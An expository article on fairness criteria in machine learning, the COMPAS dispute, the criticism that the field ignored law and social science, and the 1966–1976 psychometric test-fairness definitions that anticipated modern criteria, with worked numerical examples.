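# Fair machine learning and the older study of discrimination in law, social science and philosophy

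## Fair machine learning and the complaint that it ignores older work

Fair machine learning is research that defines, measures or enforces fairness between people or groups in systems that learn from data. These systems help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, medical care or bail. The field took shape within computer science in the 2010s, with a yearly workshop from 2014 and later its own conference. It typically produces fairness criteria, which are mathematical conditions that a system either meets or fails. Most criteria compare groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex for which discrimination law restricts unequal treatment.

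Researchers in psychometrics, law, economics, sociology and moral philosophy had by then studied discrimination for decades. Some critics, many of them computer scientists, argue that researchers in fair machine learning paid too little attention to this work. To judge whether the critics are right, readers need to know something about the fairness criteria, and to understand the criteria they need to know roughly how machine learning systems reach decisions.

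### From data to a decision

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its records list each past borrower's features (income, credit history, existing debt) and outcome (repaid or not). A learning algorithm uses patterns connecting the two to produce a function that turns a new applicant's features into a score. The textbook chapter *Classification*, the source of most of the definitions below, describes the ideal score as the probability of the outcome given the features: r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where X stands for the features and Y for the outcome, with 1 meaning repayment.

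To turn scores into decisions, the bank has to pick a threshold and approve everyone above it. The right threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If a bad loan and a missed good customer cost the same, the threshold is one half, but a default usually costs far more than a good loan earns in interest. The chapter supposes a ratio of six to one, at which the bank breaks even on applicants whose chance of repaying is six in seven, or about 86%. Someone chooses this ratio rather than deriving it from the data.

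Each decision then falls into one of four cells. An approved applicant who repays is a true positive, and one who defaults is a false positive. A refused applicant who would have repaid is a false negative, and one who would have defaulted is a true negative. (A real bank never learns how the people it refused would have done, a difficulty to which Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, devotes a chapter.) Here are invented figures for two groups of 100 applicants each:

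| | Group a, approved | Group a, refused | Group b, approved | Group b, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 40 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Would default | 10 | 40 | 16 | 64 |

The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 50% in group a and 20% in group b. The true positive rate is the share of good payers whom the bank approves, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom it approves. In group a, these are 40 of 50 and 10 of 50. The positive class can also be the undesirable one. When the task is to predict crime, the positive class is the people who offend, and a false positive is a harmless person whom the system flags as dangerous. *Classification* notes that this reversal often causes confusion.

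### The main criteria

Deleting the protected attribute from the data mostly fails to secure fairness, because other features carry the same information. In the chapter's example, visiting the website Pinterest had a slight correlation with being female in the United States. One such feature reveals little about a person, but a browsing history contains so many that a learning algorithm can infer the deleted attribute from them. The criteria therefore apply to results. In the formulas below, A is the group, D the decision (1 for approval) and R the score, and each equation must hold for every pair of groups a and b.

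Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

The invented bank approves 50% of group a and 32% of group b, so it fails the criterion. The criterion doesn't restrict which members of a group the bank picks. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, describe a perverse way to satisfy it. A model assesses men carefully and accepts 80% of them, but it assigns each woman a random number from 1 to 10 and rejects her if the number is 9 or 10. Both groups have a selection rate of 80%.

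Equal opportunity compares only people who have the good outcome, and requires equal true positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equalized odds adds the same demand for people who do not have it, so that false positive rates match as well:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

The bank passes both tests, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in each group. But both tests use the recorded outcome as a measure of merit, so passing them does little good if past injustice shaped that outcome.

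Predictive parity turns the condition around. It requires that the people whom the system selects turn out to be qualified equally often:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

Of the approved applicants, 80% repay in group a and 50% in group b. The bank fails.

Calibration within groups concerns the score, before anyone applies a threshold. A given score has to mean the same probability of the outcome in every group:

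P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

A calibrated score can still lead to decisions that violate predictive parity, since the scores of two groups may be distributed differently above the threshold. Ordinary training also tends to produce calibrated scores. *Classification* reports that a standard model trained to classify incomes from census data for California, Texas and Florida produced scores that were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups, even though calibration was not a requirement. Requiring a lender to use calibrated scores may therefore change very little.

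Individual fairness drops groups altogether and asks that similar people receive similar treatment. The idea in this form goes back to work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2011. In a later version, which Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, reproduces, a rule f is fair if for any two people u and v:

distance(u, v) ≤ ε implies distance(f(u), f(v)) ≤ ε′

Here ε and ε′ are small limits, one on how far apart the people are and one on how far apart their treatment may be. The formula depends on the distance between people but does not define how to measure it. Mulligan and colleagues add that even with a good measure, treating similar people similarly does not establish that the treatment is justified. Chiodo also cites a 2018 result by Dwork and a co-author that a chain of fair rules need not be fair.

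The bank's mixed record is no accident of the figures. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The share of approved applicants who repay is then

TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Equalized odds requires the true positive rate and false positive rate to be the same for both groups. If the groups' base rates differ, their positive predictive values then differ too, which violates predictive parity. The exceptions are classifiers that make no false positives or find no true positives.

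### One word in four disciplines

That conflict became public in 2016, over a tool named COMPAS that estimates the risk that an arrested person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida. Among people who had no new arrest within two years, black arrestees had received a high-risk label at nearly twice the rate of white ones. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that a given score corresponded to the same risk of re-arrest whatever a person's race. Mulligan and colleagues, who use the case to show what happens when disciplines share a word and not its meaning, point out that the two sides did not disagree about how the tool performed. ProPublica wanted equal false positive rates and Northpointe wanted calibration. The maxim that like cases deserve like treatment does not settle it, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic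 Fairness* observes, it supports either measure. (The encyclopedia calls Northpointe's measure "predictive parity". Names for the criteria vary from author to author.)

Both sides treated fairness as a programmer would, as a property of the tool's inputs and outputs that one checks by comparing rates. A lawyer would ask whether the tool treats people differently because of race, whether a neutral rule burdens one group without adequate justification, and whether the defendant could see and contest the data and the reasoning. Fairness in law covers procedure as well as outcome, and error rates do not measure procedure.

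A philosopher might ask what the state owes the person it is dealing with, and whether bad luck in the circumstances of birth should count against anyone. A social scientist would want to know what arrest records measure, given how police choose whom to arrest, and how courts use the resulting score. On the use of scores, Mulligan and colleagues cite fieldwork by the sociologist Angèle Christin, who found probation officers adjusting the information they entered until the tool gave the score they thought right. If that is common, we can learn rather little about the fairness of the process from the fairness of the formula. Engineers use "algorithm" to mean the procedure inside the machine, while many social scientists mean the machine together with the people and institutions around it.

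### The complaint

Some critics are harsher than others. Chiodo, a mathematician who teaches ethics to mathematicians at Cambridge, says that computer scientists and mathematicians have taken it upon themselves to "single-handedly define" fairness, which philosophers have not agreed on after thousands of years. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017), an overview of political philosophy for the field, is milder. It says that the new definitions echo old philosophical debates, and acknowledges that some of the founding papers refer to political philosophy, though in a "limited and somewhat ad-hoc way". *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) still describes the field as "predominantly shaped by Computer Science".

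The complaint is that researchers in fair machine learning took up questions that older disciplines had already studied, made little or faulty use of those disciplines' findings, and left the field or the public worse off as a result. A critic has to establish all three claims. Finding a modern formula in an old paper shows that the older work came first, but not that anyone was worse off for not reading it.

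Some computer scientists acknowledged that the subject was not theirs alone. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017), a statement of the field's aims from within it, says that it does not intend to judge what behaviour is fair and calls the expertise of lawyers and social scientists "essential" for establishing general principles. Dwork, asked by an interviewer whose responsibility it is to keep software from discriminating, said that an ethicist could better answer that. Chiodo finds this reply unsatisfactory, arguing that ethicists are unlikely to follow the mathematics and that a question passed to them may therefore get no competent answer from anyone. Kilbertus's thesis acknowledges that various fields studied these issues long before computers and offers its own definitions only as candidates for what some people consider fair, but it also tells readers who care only about methods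 that they may skip the chapter on philosophy.

"Neglect" covers at least three failings. Rediscovery means presenting an old result as new. *Classification* acknowledges, for instance, that specialists in educational testing knew similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s. Mistranslation means borrowing a term and changing its meaning. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, accuse computer scientists of this for using "disparate impact", the name of a US legal doctrine, for a ratio of two selection rates. Omission means failing to ask a relevant question. Much of the argument about COMPAS, for example, was about the tool and left out the bail hearing in which a judge would use it.

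Each of these failings needs a different kind of proof. A critic can show rediscovery with dates, matching formulas and the later papers' citations, and mistranslation by comparing the two definitions. Omission is harder to establish, because the critic must argue both that the question mattered and that researchers across a large literature failed to ask it, and a single good counterexample weakens the second claim.

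Watkins and Chen's subtitle calls their story one of "epistemic trespassing". The term comes from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, whose *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) defines trespassers as thinkers who are competent to judge well in one field but move to another where they are not, and "pass judgment nevertheless". Competence here means having enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Ballantyne's opening example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who declared that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat diseases, and accused the medical establishment of fraud when its studies found otherwise.

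Ballantyne argues that trespass is easiest to commit and hardest to notice on what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. Whether a lending algorithm discriminates is such a question. He also distinguishes investigating a question in someone else's field, which may be proper, from holding confident opinions about it. By that standard, a computer scientist can study discrimination without trespassing, but may well trespass by certifying, based on a ratio, that a system does not discriminate.

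The charge can also be made in the other direction, against lawyers who make claims about what a classifier can do and against the critics themselves. Chiodo, for example, applies the label "demographic parity" to Dwork and colleagues' definition, which compares individuals and does not involve selection rates.

### What neglect could cost

If researchers neglect older work, the mildest result would be wasted effort, either because they rederive published results or because, as Ballantyne points out, experts spend their time refuting outsiders' mistakes. Neglect could also lead to wrong conclusions, as when two parties disagree about what fairness means but think they disagree about a tool. Mulligan and colleagues say this happened in the COMPAS debate, though that is a judgment about one well-known dispute and not a measurement.

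Legal exposure is a third possibility. Watkins and Chen found that fairness software packages had at least 600,000 downloads by February 2022, and that most of the packages they surveyed suggested a threshold drawn from US employment guidelines. The download figure is a count, but the claim that users of the software thereby run legal risks is an argument from what the law requires. Chiodo offers students an even more speculative, hypothetical case in which a rejected job applicant sues and the company tells the judge that it has mathematically proven its algorithm fair. The proof gives the algorithm a "Teflon coating" that makes it very hard for a claimant to challenge.

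Harm to people matters most and is the hardest to trace to its source. ProPublica's figures for Broward County measure a tool's errors, and a false high-risk label can contribute to keeping someone in jail. But to blame those errors on the neglect of older scholarship, a critic would have to show that designers who had read it would have built a different tool or none at all.

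## How much the fields read each other, and why they often do not

Critics of fair machine learning complain partly about what its researchers read. The topics, definitions and citations in published papers give some evidence of this. Several teams have examined large samples of fairness papers, and their results support the charge that the field is narrow. The results are weaker evidence that the field ignored the older study of discrimination, because none of the teams counted references to that work.

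### What reviewers found in the papers

Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed the largest sample of papers, 1,570 from computer science and law, selected from 6,027 search results. They searched Web of Science, the legal database HeinOnline and the proceedings of two conferences that began in 2018, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). They recorded whether each paper focused on a domain such as credit or criminal justice. They did not count a paper as focused on criminal justice just because it tested an algorithm on the COMPAS data. It had to go further, for instance by consulting experts or considering the law of that domain. By this standard, 12% of papers were domain-specific in 2016 and 28% in 2023.

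Many domains have their own laws, so a paper about no particular domain, such as one proposing a general classification method, has little occasion to discuss them. Legal authors were far more likely than computer scientists to pick a domain. One of them, Hertza, asked in 2018 whether a US credit-reporting statute from the 1970s still protects borrowers. The statute lets people see their loan histories, but lenders now also use browsing records and social media profiles.

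Papers by authors with purely legal expertise covered the narrowest range of technologies, and nearly all of them discussed either classification or "AI" as a general phenomenon. Both groups almost entirely overlooked disabled people. Lenders and Oloo found only eight papers on disability across fifteen years of research. Fair treatment of disabled people often means reasonable accommodation, which is adjusting a test or a workplace to the individual. Criteria that compare the rates of two groups do not express that idea.

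The comparison between disciplines is less reliable than the sample size suggests. Lenders and Oloo identified many authors' fields from what those authors had listed in a database, and found that many computer scientists listed "Law" only because fairness has legal implications. They therefore left mixed labels out of the comparison, which was sensible but also removed the people most likely to have read both literatures. They also coded only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed a legal discussion in the body of a paper.

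Definitions of fairness differ between disciplines as well as topics. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 works from the human sciences, including law, sociology and communication. All 45 reviews treated fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes results, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the system. Of the 25 works from the human sciences, 23 treated fairness as shaped by history, power and inequality.

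The selection rules helped to produce this contrast. One of the two inclusion criteria for the human-science sample was that a work criticise engineers' approaches to fairness. The search also required words such as "algorithm" or "AI", and the works that qualified dated from 2016 to 2025. The study therefore compares engineers with their contemporary critics, not with the older scholars they are supposed to have neglected. The engineers were also less narrow in their thinking than the definitions imply, since the difficulty their reviews mentioned most often was that fairness depends on context.

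Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, reached a similar conclusion from 310 articles, most of which treated fairness as a technical matter. They compared this work with organisational justice, a theory that management researchers have used since the 1980s. The theory covers who receives what, whether people's treatment matches what they contributed, and how decisions are made. Research on algorithmic bias has mostly studied how benefits are distributed. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, found the same imbalance at the field's main conference, where most fairness papers dealt with differences in outcome between groups and few with procedure.

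Chien, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research*, examined how data was handled in 139 papers from AIES and FAccT, published between 2018 and 2022. Each paper had a formal definition of fairness and a model that makes decisions. Most (89.7%) did not define the labels they used for attributes such as race, gender and age. The papers rarely made clear whether people had described themselves or someone else had classified them. Some datasets had a third gender category, which the papers generally dropped from the analysis. Only 15.9% of the papers acknowledged any limitation of a dataset.

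This is probably better evidence for the complaint than a citation count would be, because a social scientist would expect a paper to explain how it measured its central variable, whatever it cites. But the sample is limited to papers with a formal definition, so the figures describe only the mathematical part of the two conferences.

The most recent count, *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), is the least relevant to disciplines. It analysed the countries, institutions and citations of 692 papers on AI bias, nearly all from 2015 onward. Authors in the United States led 58.3% of the papers on general fairness methods, but an author's country does not show their discipline. *Whose fairness?* also compared papers' total citations with their citations from within the sample. The ratio was about 28 to 1 for general fairness and 77 to 1 for health, and Shrestha and colleagues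 interpret the lower ratio as heavy reliance on the field's own foundational work.

That interpretation goes beyond the evidence. The citations a fairness paper receives show who uses it, not what fairness researchers read. General fairness also makes up 46% of the sample, and that share alone gives its papers many potential citers within the same category.

### What a count can and cannot settle

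Even if a study showed that fairness researchers mostly cite each other, we would still need to know whether this is unusual. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) traced 573,126 citation links among papers on language processing, machine learning and computer vision. In 2022–2024, each community cited itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as it would have if authors had chosen what to cite without regard to field, even though these are neighbouring parts of one discipline with similar training and methods. We should therefore expect some distance between computer science and law. To show that fairness researchers are especially insular, a critic would need to compare them with researchers in other fields, and no study in this group has done so.

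A citation is also poor evidence of understanding. Xiang (2019) points out in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* that fairness researchers regularly use terms from US anti-discrimination law with meanings that differ from the legal ones. A program that counts legal terms or references would overestimate how well these researchers know the law, and underestimate the knowledge of a researcher who learned it from a colleague and cited nothing.

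The remedy is to read the papers, which is slow. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023) did this for intersectionality, the study of how forms of oppression such as racism and sexism combine. Annotators judged how far AI fairness papers that cite this scholarship engage with it. Because of the work involved, the sample was limited to 30 papers, and three annotators assessed only 11 of those. It is hard to judge a field that publishes hundreds of papers a year from so small a sample.

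The choice of search terms and databases also affects the larger samples. Lenders and Oloo dropped phrases like "bias in machine learning" because "bias" has a purely mathematical meaning and brought in too many results. They acknowledge that searching for general terms such as "AI" may have missed specialised work. Shrestha and colleagues relied on databases that mainly index English-language publications from richer countries, so some of the concentration they found may result from the databases' coverage.

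*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) says that surveys of fair machine learning explain the mathematics well but often leave out its philosophical and legal groundings. This is partial evidence, since the guide presents itself as the remedy and does not count the surveys that have this gap.

### Evidence of reading across fields

The best evidence against the complaint comes from FAccT. Laufer and colleagues coded 224 papers from the conference's first four years, 2018 to 2021. They classed 61.3% as science and engineering and 29.7% as humanities, social science or arts. They also labelled 11.3% as philosophy and 9.9% as law (a paper could have several labels). In a statistical model of the papers' vocabulary, legal, social-science and ethical topics grew over the period. One of the largest clusters in the network of citations around the conference centred on social science, ethics and accountability.

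The team also surveyed people who had written, reviewed or organised for FAccT. Respondents gave the conference an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing its members to ideas from other disciplines, but only 3.11 for the effect of mixed backgrounds on peer review. One complained of people who meet "a handful of papers, persons, and ideas" outside their expertise and then think they can produce new scholarship, which is close to what Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, and they may care more than most about the conference's direction.

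These results are also getting old. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected 942 FAccT papers up to July 2025, so the four-year study covers less than a quarter of them. FAccT is also where one would expect to find interdisciplinary work, so its record is weak evidence about fairness papers at general machine learning conferences.

Some computer scientists drew on law from the start. In 2008 Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini published *Discrimination-aware data mining*, which took its notion of discrimination from civil rights law. It formalised redlining, which is refusing credit by neighbourhood in a way that excludes a racial group, and showed that deleting the protected attribute does not prevent it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) cited Kenneth Arrow's theory of discrimination and other work in economics and law. The complaint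 is therefore false of the field as a whole, but it remains plausible of the typical paper, mainly because of what Chien and colleagues found about undefined labels and what several reviews found about the emphasis on outcomes.

### Five traps

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues offer the best-known explanation of why capable researchers leave so much out. They blame abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs while ignoring everything around it. They argue that fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and workplaces, of which a tool is only one part. They draw on science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and social arrangements affect each other, to describe five "traps" that fairness research falls into.

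The framing trap is to model only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. A vendor may guarantee that a risk tool keeps racial disparity below some limit, provided the court uses certain thresholds. But judges follow such tools inconsistently. In a hypothetical case, a tool recommends release for 60 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow every recommendation for the first group, but detain a third of the people in the second group whom the tool would release. The release rates are then 60% and 40%, so the guarantee about the tool does not protect defendants from unequal release rates.

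Portability means reusing a solution in a setting whose assumptions differ. Selbst and colleagues cite a method for putting a "fair wrapper" around any classifier, whatever it classifies. Lenders and Oloo recount problems in Bangladesh with an algorithm that predicted British A-level grades for students who could not sit the exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. The algorithm relied on mock exams, which are uncommon in schools there, so students had to take hurriedly arranged tests. Where a school had no records of past results, the algorithm used international averages, which were lower than the Bangladeshi schools' actual results.

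The formalism trap is the mistake of assuming that a formula can capture the full meaning of a social concept. For example, an employer who fires a woman because of her sex breaks the law, but the outcome would be the same if the employer had fired her for a lawful reason. A criterion that examines only outcomes cannot tell the two cases apart. Selbst and colleagues add that fairness depends on context and is politically contested, and that fixing one definition in code therefore means taking a side.

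Introducing a tool can also change the institution that adopts it, which is called the ripple effect trap. Judges sentence people for several reasons, including deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people off the streets. A risk score measures only how dangerous someone is, so judges who see one may give the other purposes less weight, although nobody decided that they should. Older research could have warned of this sort of effect. The sociologist Steve Barley studied two otherwise identical hospitals that acquired CT scanners, and found that the machines became a resource in an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians.

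The last of the five, solutionism, is the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no new technology. Bail tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. Selbst and colleagues ask whether missing court is a proxy for being poor. If people miss hearings because they cannot afford the journey or the time off work, paying for the journey might help more than improving the forecast. A researcher who begins with the forecast may never consider this. In Valença and de Souza Santos's comparison, seven of the 25 human-science works proposed refusing to build certain systems, but refusal does not appear among the practices drawn from the 45 software engineering reviews.

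Selbst and colleagues say that almost all the papers proposing fairness definitions define the system too narrowly, but they give examples rather than a count. More seriously, every model leaves something out, so any model can be accused of framing too narrowly. The objection matters only where the omission would change the judgment about fairness. In the bail example it clearly would, since judges' choices turn equal recommendations into unequal releases. The framing objection is much weaker for a tool that decides without a human in between, though the other objections may still apply.

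Selbst and colleagues also acknowledge that many fairness researchers knew their definitions left out the procedural and contextual aspects of fairness. Ignorance therefore cannot explain why those researchers left them out.

### Training, careers and shared data

Computer scientists' training is one likely reason the fields often do not read each other. Introductory computer science courses teach abstraction on the first day, according to Selbst and colleagues, and programmers learn to admire code that works anywhere. Machine learning fits this habit because it sorts problems by type of task. Predicting reoffending, loan default and poor job performance are all binary classification tasks, so a better algorithm for one appears to be better for all three. A method built for one county's bail hearings, using knowledge of its judges, would be less elegant by this standard and have fewer users.

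Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) give evidence of working pressures inside the field in *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, based on interviews in 2022 with ten senior computer scientists in Europe. Those who had started working on fairness early remembered that computer scientists cared about speed and scale and did not regard fairness as a serious topic. One recalled searching the web for "fair analytics" and finding only a job fair for analysts. Early contributors won their colleagues over by running experiments on a dataset and showing that it contained groups who suffered discrimination. Computer scientists could recognise a dataset, a metric and an accuracy score as research, so the subject gained acceptance in a form that had little place for legal doctrine or fieldwork.

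Once fairness became fashionable, the number of new papers became an obstacle to reading other fields. One interviewee said there were "more publications than you can ever read", and several spent much of their time keeping up with new papers or producing their own. People who cannot keep up with new work in their own field are unlikely to turn to employment law or the sociology of the 1970s. Publishing also comes first; one professor described writing an initial paper on a topic and then using it to obtain funding.

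Funded projects typically last three to five years, and laboratories tend to staff them with people who already have contracts, so a team takes on the questions its members can answer. The first thing teams cut is work with the people a system affects. Even researchers who were interested in social science lacked the time to do it properly. One could not think of a project that had got as far as involving a real end user. Another wanted to test how users perceived an algorithm and, to save time, asked his colleagues to stand in for them. A third sent doctoral students to do "short ethnographic studies" that took several days and involved no formal training, whereas ethnographers normally spend long periods with the people they study.

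Shared datasets make the technical route even easier. When two teams test their methods on the same data, they can compare results, and reviewers can check the comparison. Laufer and colleagues identified 75 FAccT papers that relied on an existing dataset. Adult Income appeared in 14 of them, COMPAS in 13 and German Credit in eight. A ready-made dataset comes with its groups and outcomes already labelled, so an author can publish without asking who recorded them or why. The COMPAS data, for example, record arrests rather than crimes. Software toolkits also provide the standard metrics ready-made. Researchers do use many other datasets, and Chien and colleagues found 124 different ones across their 139 papers.

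In a study of US tax audits, computer scientists worked with economists, legal researchers and staff of the government's Office of Tax Analysis to find out whether Black taxpayers were audited at a different rate from other taxpayers. The records did not state anyone's race, so the team first had to infer it accurately. They also had to look for remedies that the tax authority could afford. Such problems do not arise when researchers use a benchmark dataset that records race, and Lenders and Oloo note in describing the project that fairness research often ignores them.

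Ten interviews are too few to show how common any of these pressures are. Most of the interviewees belonged to a single EU-funded project, and Fahimi and colleagues warn that people asked about their past decisions tend to make them sound more reasonable than they were. Still, the accounts are consistent with one another, and they explain why researchers who know about the traps keep falling into them.

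One of the ten, a professor in Belgium and an early contributor to the field, thought there was little to explain. In his view, computer scientists should concentrate on distortions in the data and leave political questions to others. If he is right, some of what critics call neglect is a division of labour. But that division needs lawyers who can use the technical results, and most of the legal papers that Lenders and Oloo reviewed discussed the technology only in general terms.

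## Fair tests from 1966 to 1976 and the return of their definitions

The best evidence for the criticism that computer scientists repeated older work comes from educational and employment testing. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and other mental traits, defined most of today's group fairness criteria between 1966 and 1976. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) compares the formulas of that decade with those of machine learning and finds that several are identical.

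A test resembles a simple machine learning model. Its questions are the features, its score is usually a weighted sum of the answers, and a college or employer accepts people who score above a cut-off. The score is supposed to predict a later outcome, such as college grades or job performance.

### Why the Civil Rights Act led to formulas

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited racial discrimination by employers and by institutions that receive federal money, including universities. Many employers and universities used tests to select people, and minority applicants often had lower average scores. The gap could mean that a test understated what those applicants could do, or that it correctly measured the effects of poor schooling. Once discrimination was illegal, employers and colleges had a strong reason to find out which explanation was correct.

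An early dispute concerned Leon Myart, a Black applicant for a job at Motorola. In 1964 an examiner for the Illinois Fair Employment Practices Commission found that Motorola had discriminated against him, because its five-minute screening test made no allowance for the disadvantages of some groups. The Illinois Supreme Court then found that Myart had passed the test and declined to rule on whether it was fair.

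In 1966, the new federal agency for equal employment interpreted discrimination to include practices that harmed a protected group, whether or not the employer intended the harm (Camilli, 2006, *Test fairness*). An employer with no prejudice might therefore need evidence to defend its test. The psychologist Robert Guion wrote that year that illegal discrimination was largely an ethical matter, but that meeting one's ethical responsibility "begins with technical competence".

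Black organisations wanted limits on testing itself, not just better statistics. The Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardised tests in 1969, and in 1974 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, demanded one on tests that had not been corrected for cultural bias. Defenders of testing replied that alternatives such as interviews would let in more subjective bias.

### One test under every criterion

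Suppose 100 people from each of two groups take a pass-or-fail test for a training course. In group a 60 people are qualified, and in group b 30 are, meaning they would complete the course. The test has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 24 |
| Qualified and rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Unqualified and selected | 8 | 14 |
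| Unqualified and rejected | 32 | 56 |
| Total selected | 56 | 38 |

Under the oldest definition, which Guion gave in 1966, an employer discriminates unfairly if people with equal chances of succeeding in the job have unequal chances of getting it. Hutchinson and Mitchell regard this as a special case of individual fairness, in which two people are similar if they have the same chance of success. If the college knows only an applicant's group and test result, it can distinguish four kinds of people. Those who passed have an 86% chance of success in group a and 63% in group b, while those who failed have a 27% chance in group a and 10% in group b. The test can't violate Guion's rule, but only because no two kinds have the same chance. Guion recognized that nobody can observe a person's probability of success. An employer has to estimate it with a model, and sees only whether the people it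 hired succeeded.

Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, defined a test as biased if a single regression line fitted to everyone consistently predicts outcomes that are too high or too low for one group. The regression line is the straight line that best predicts the outcome from the score. The nearest modern equivalent is calibration within groups, since both criteria require a score to have the same meaning whoever obtained it.

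T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service examined how well the SAT, a college admission test, predicted grades at three racially integrated colleges. She identified Black students from admissions records, an NAACP list and class photographs. She found no significant difference between the regression lines for Black and white students at the two eastern colleges. At the third, in the southwest, the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so by her definition it was slightly biased in their favour. This conclusion assumes that grades measure achievement fairly. As Hutchinson and Mitchell point out, the SAT may be biased against Black students but less so than the grades.

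By Cleary's criterion, the invented test is biased in the same direction, in favour of group b. In the two groups together, 72 of the 94 people who passed are qualified (77%), as are 18 of the 106 who failed (17%). These percentages, used as the common predictions for both groups, are too high for group b, where the true figures are 63% and 10%, and too low for group a.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could satisfy this criterion and still exclude most of the capable people in the lower-scoring group. He proposed that each group should receive places in proportion to its qualified members. That means the ratio

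(number selected) / (number qualified)

should be the same in every group. It is 56/60 = 0.93 in group a and 38/30 = 1.27 in group b, so the test fails again, and again to the advantage of group b. Thorndike's ratio has no counterpart among the standard criteria of machine learning. He also thought that fairness depended on how an institution used the scores rather than on the scores themselves, and he was willing to set different cut-offs for different groups.

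Nancy Cole took the applicant's side more firmly. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, a research report that became a journal article in 1973, argued that people who would succeed if selected should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. In symbols, with X for the score, Y for later performance, and a pass mark for each, this is

P(X above the cut-off | Y above the pass mark, group a) = P(X above the cut-off | Y above the pass mark, group b)

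Computer scientists now call this criterion equal opportunity, and Cole called it the "equal opportunity model". The invented test satisfies it because it selects 80% of the qualified people in each group.

Cole argued mainly that the institution should bear the consequences when a test predicts poorly. Under the older models, an institution that predicts one group's performance poorly tends to select fewer people from that group, because it can identify few of them as likely to succeed. The equal opportunity model requires the institution to select more of them, enough that people who could have done the work do not bear the consequences of its mistakes.

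Cole showed how much the choice of model matters by applying the models to the same hypothetical applicants, 100 from a minority and 400 from the majority, who compete for 100 places. In one case the regression lines are identical but the minority has lower average scores and performance. Selecting the applicants with the best predicted performance admits 4.5% of the minority and 23.9% of the majority. Thorndike's ratio raises the minority figure to 13.3%, and equal opportunity raises it to 16.4%. In another case the test predicts less well for the minority. Selection by predicted performance then admits none of them, although 15.9% could succeed. Equal opportunity only modestly lowers the share of selected applicants who succeed in this second case, from 81% to 75%. These figures come from assumed normal distributions, though Cole based the cases on patterns found in studies of real colleges.

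Robert Linn described the converse criterion in 1973 without advocating it. The criterion, now called predictive parity, requires that the people selected from each group succeed equally often. Here 48 of the 56 people selected from group a are qualified (0.86), but only 24 of the 38 selected from group b are (0.63), so the selections don't meet the criterion.

In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick extended both criteria to the people a test rejects, in the lead article of a journal issue on the subject. The first pair requires equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates across groups, which together make equalized odds. The second requires selected people to be qualified equally often across groups, and rejected people to be unqualified equally often. The invented test satisfies the first pair but fails the second, since 73% of the people it rejects in group a are unqualified,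 compared with 90% in group b.

| Requirement | Year | Modern name | Group a | Group b | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of hiring for equal chance of success | 1966 | Individual fairness (special case) | n/a | n/a | Trivially |
| No consistent error of prediction | 1966 | Calibration within groups (close) | Too low | Too high | No |
| Equal ratio of selected to qualified | 1971 | None in common use | 0.93 | 1.27 | No |
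| No correlation between group and score | 1971 | Demographic parity (close) | 56% selected | 38% selected | No |
| Equal true positive rates | 1973 | Equal opportunity | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Selected people equally often qualified | 1973 | Predictive parity | 0.86 | 0.63 | No |
| Equal true positive and true negative rates | 1976 | Equalized odds | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 | Yes |
| Selected equally often qualified, rejected equally often unqualified | 1976 | Conditional use accuracy equality | 0.86, 0.73 | 0.63, 0.90 | No |

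Lawyers for both groups could accept every number in the first table and still complain, the lawyer for group b about the selection rates and the lawyer for group a about nearly everything else except the error rates, which are equal.

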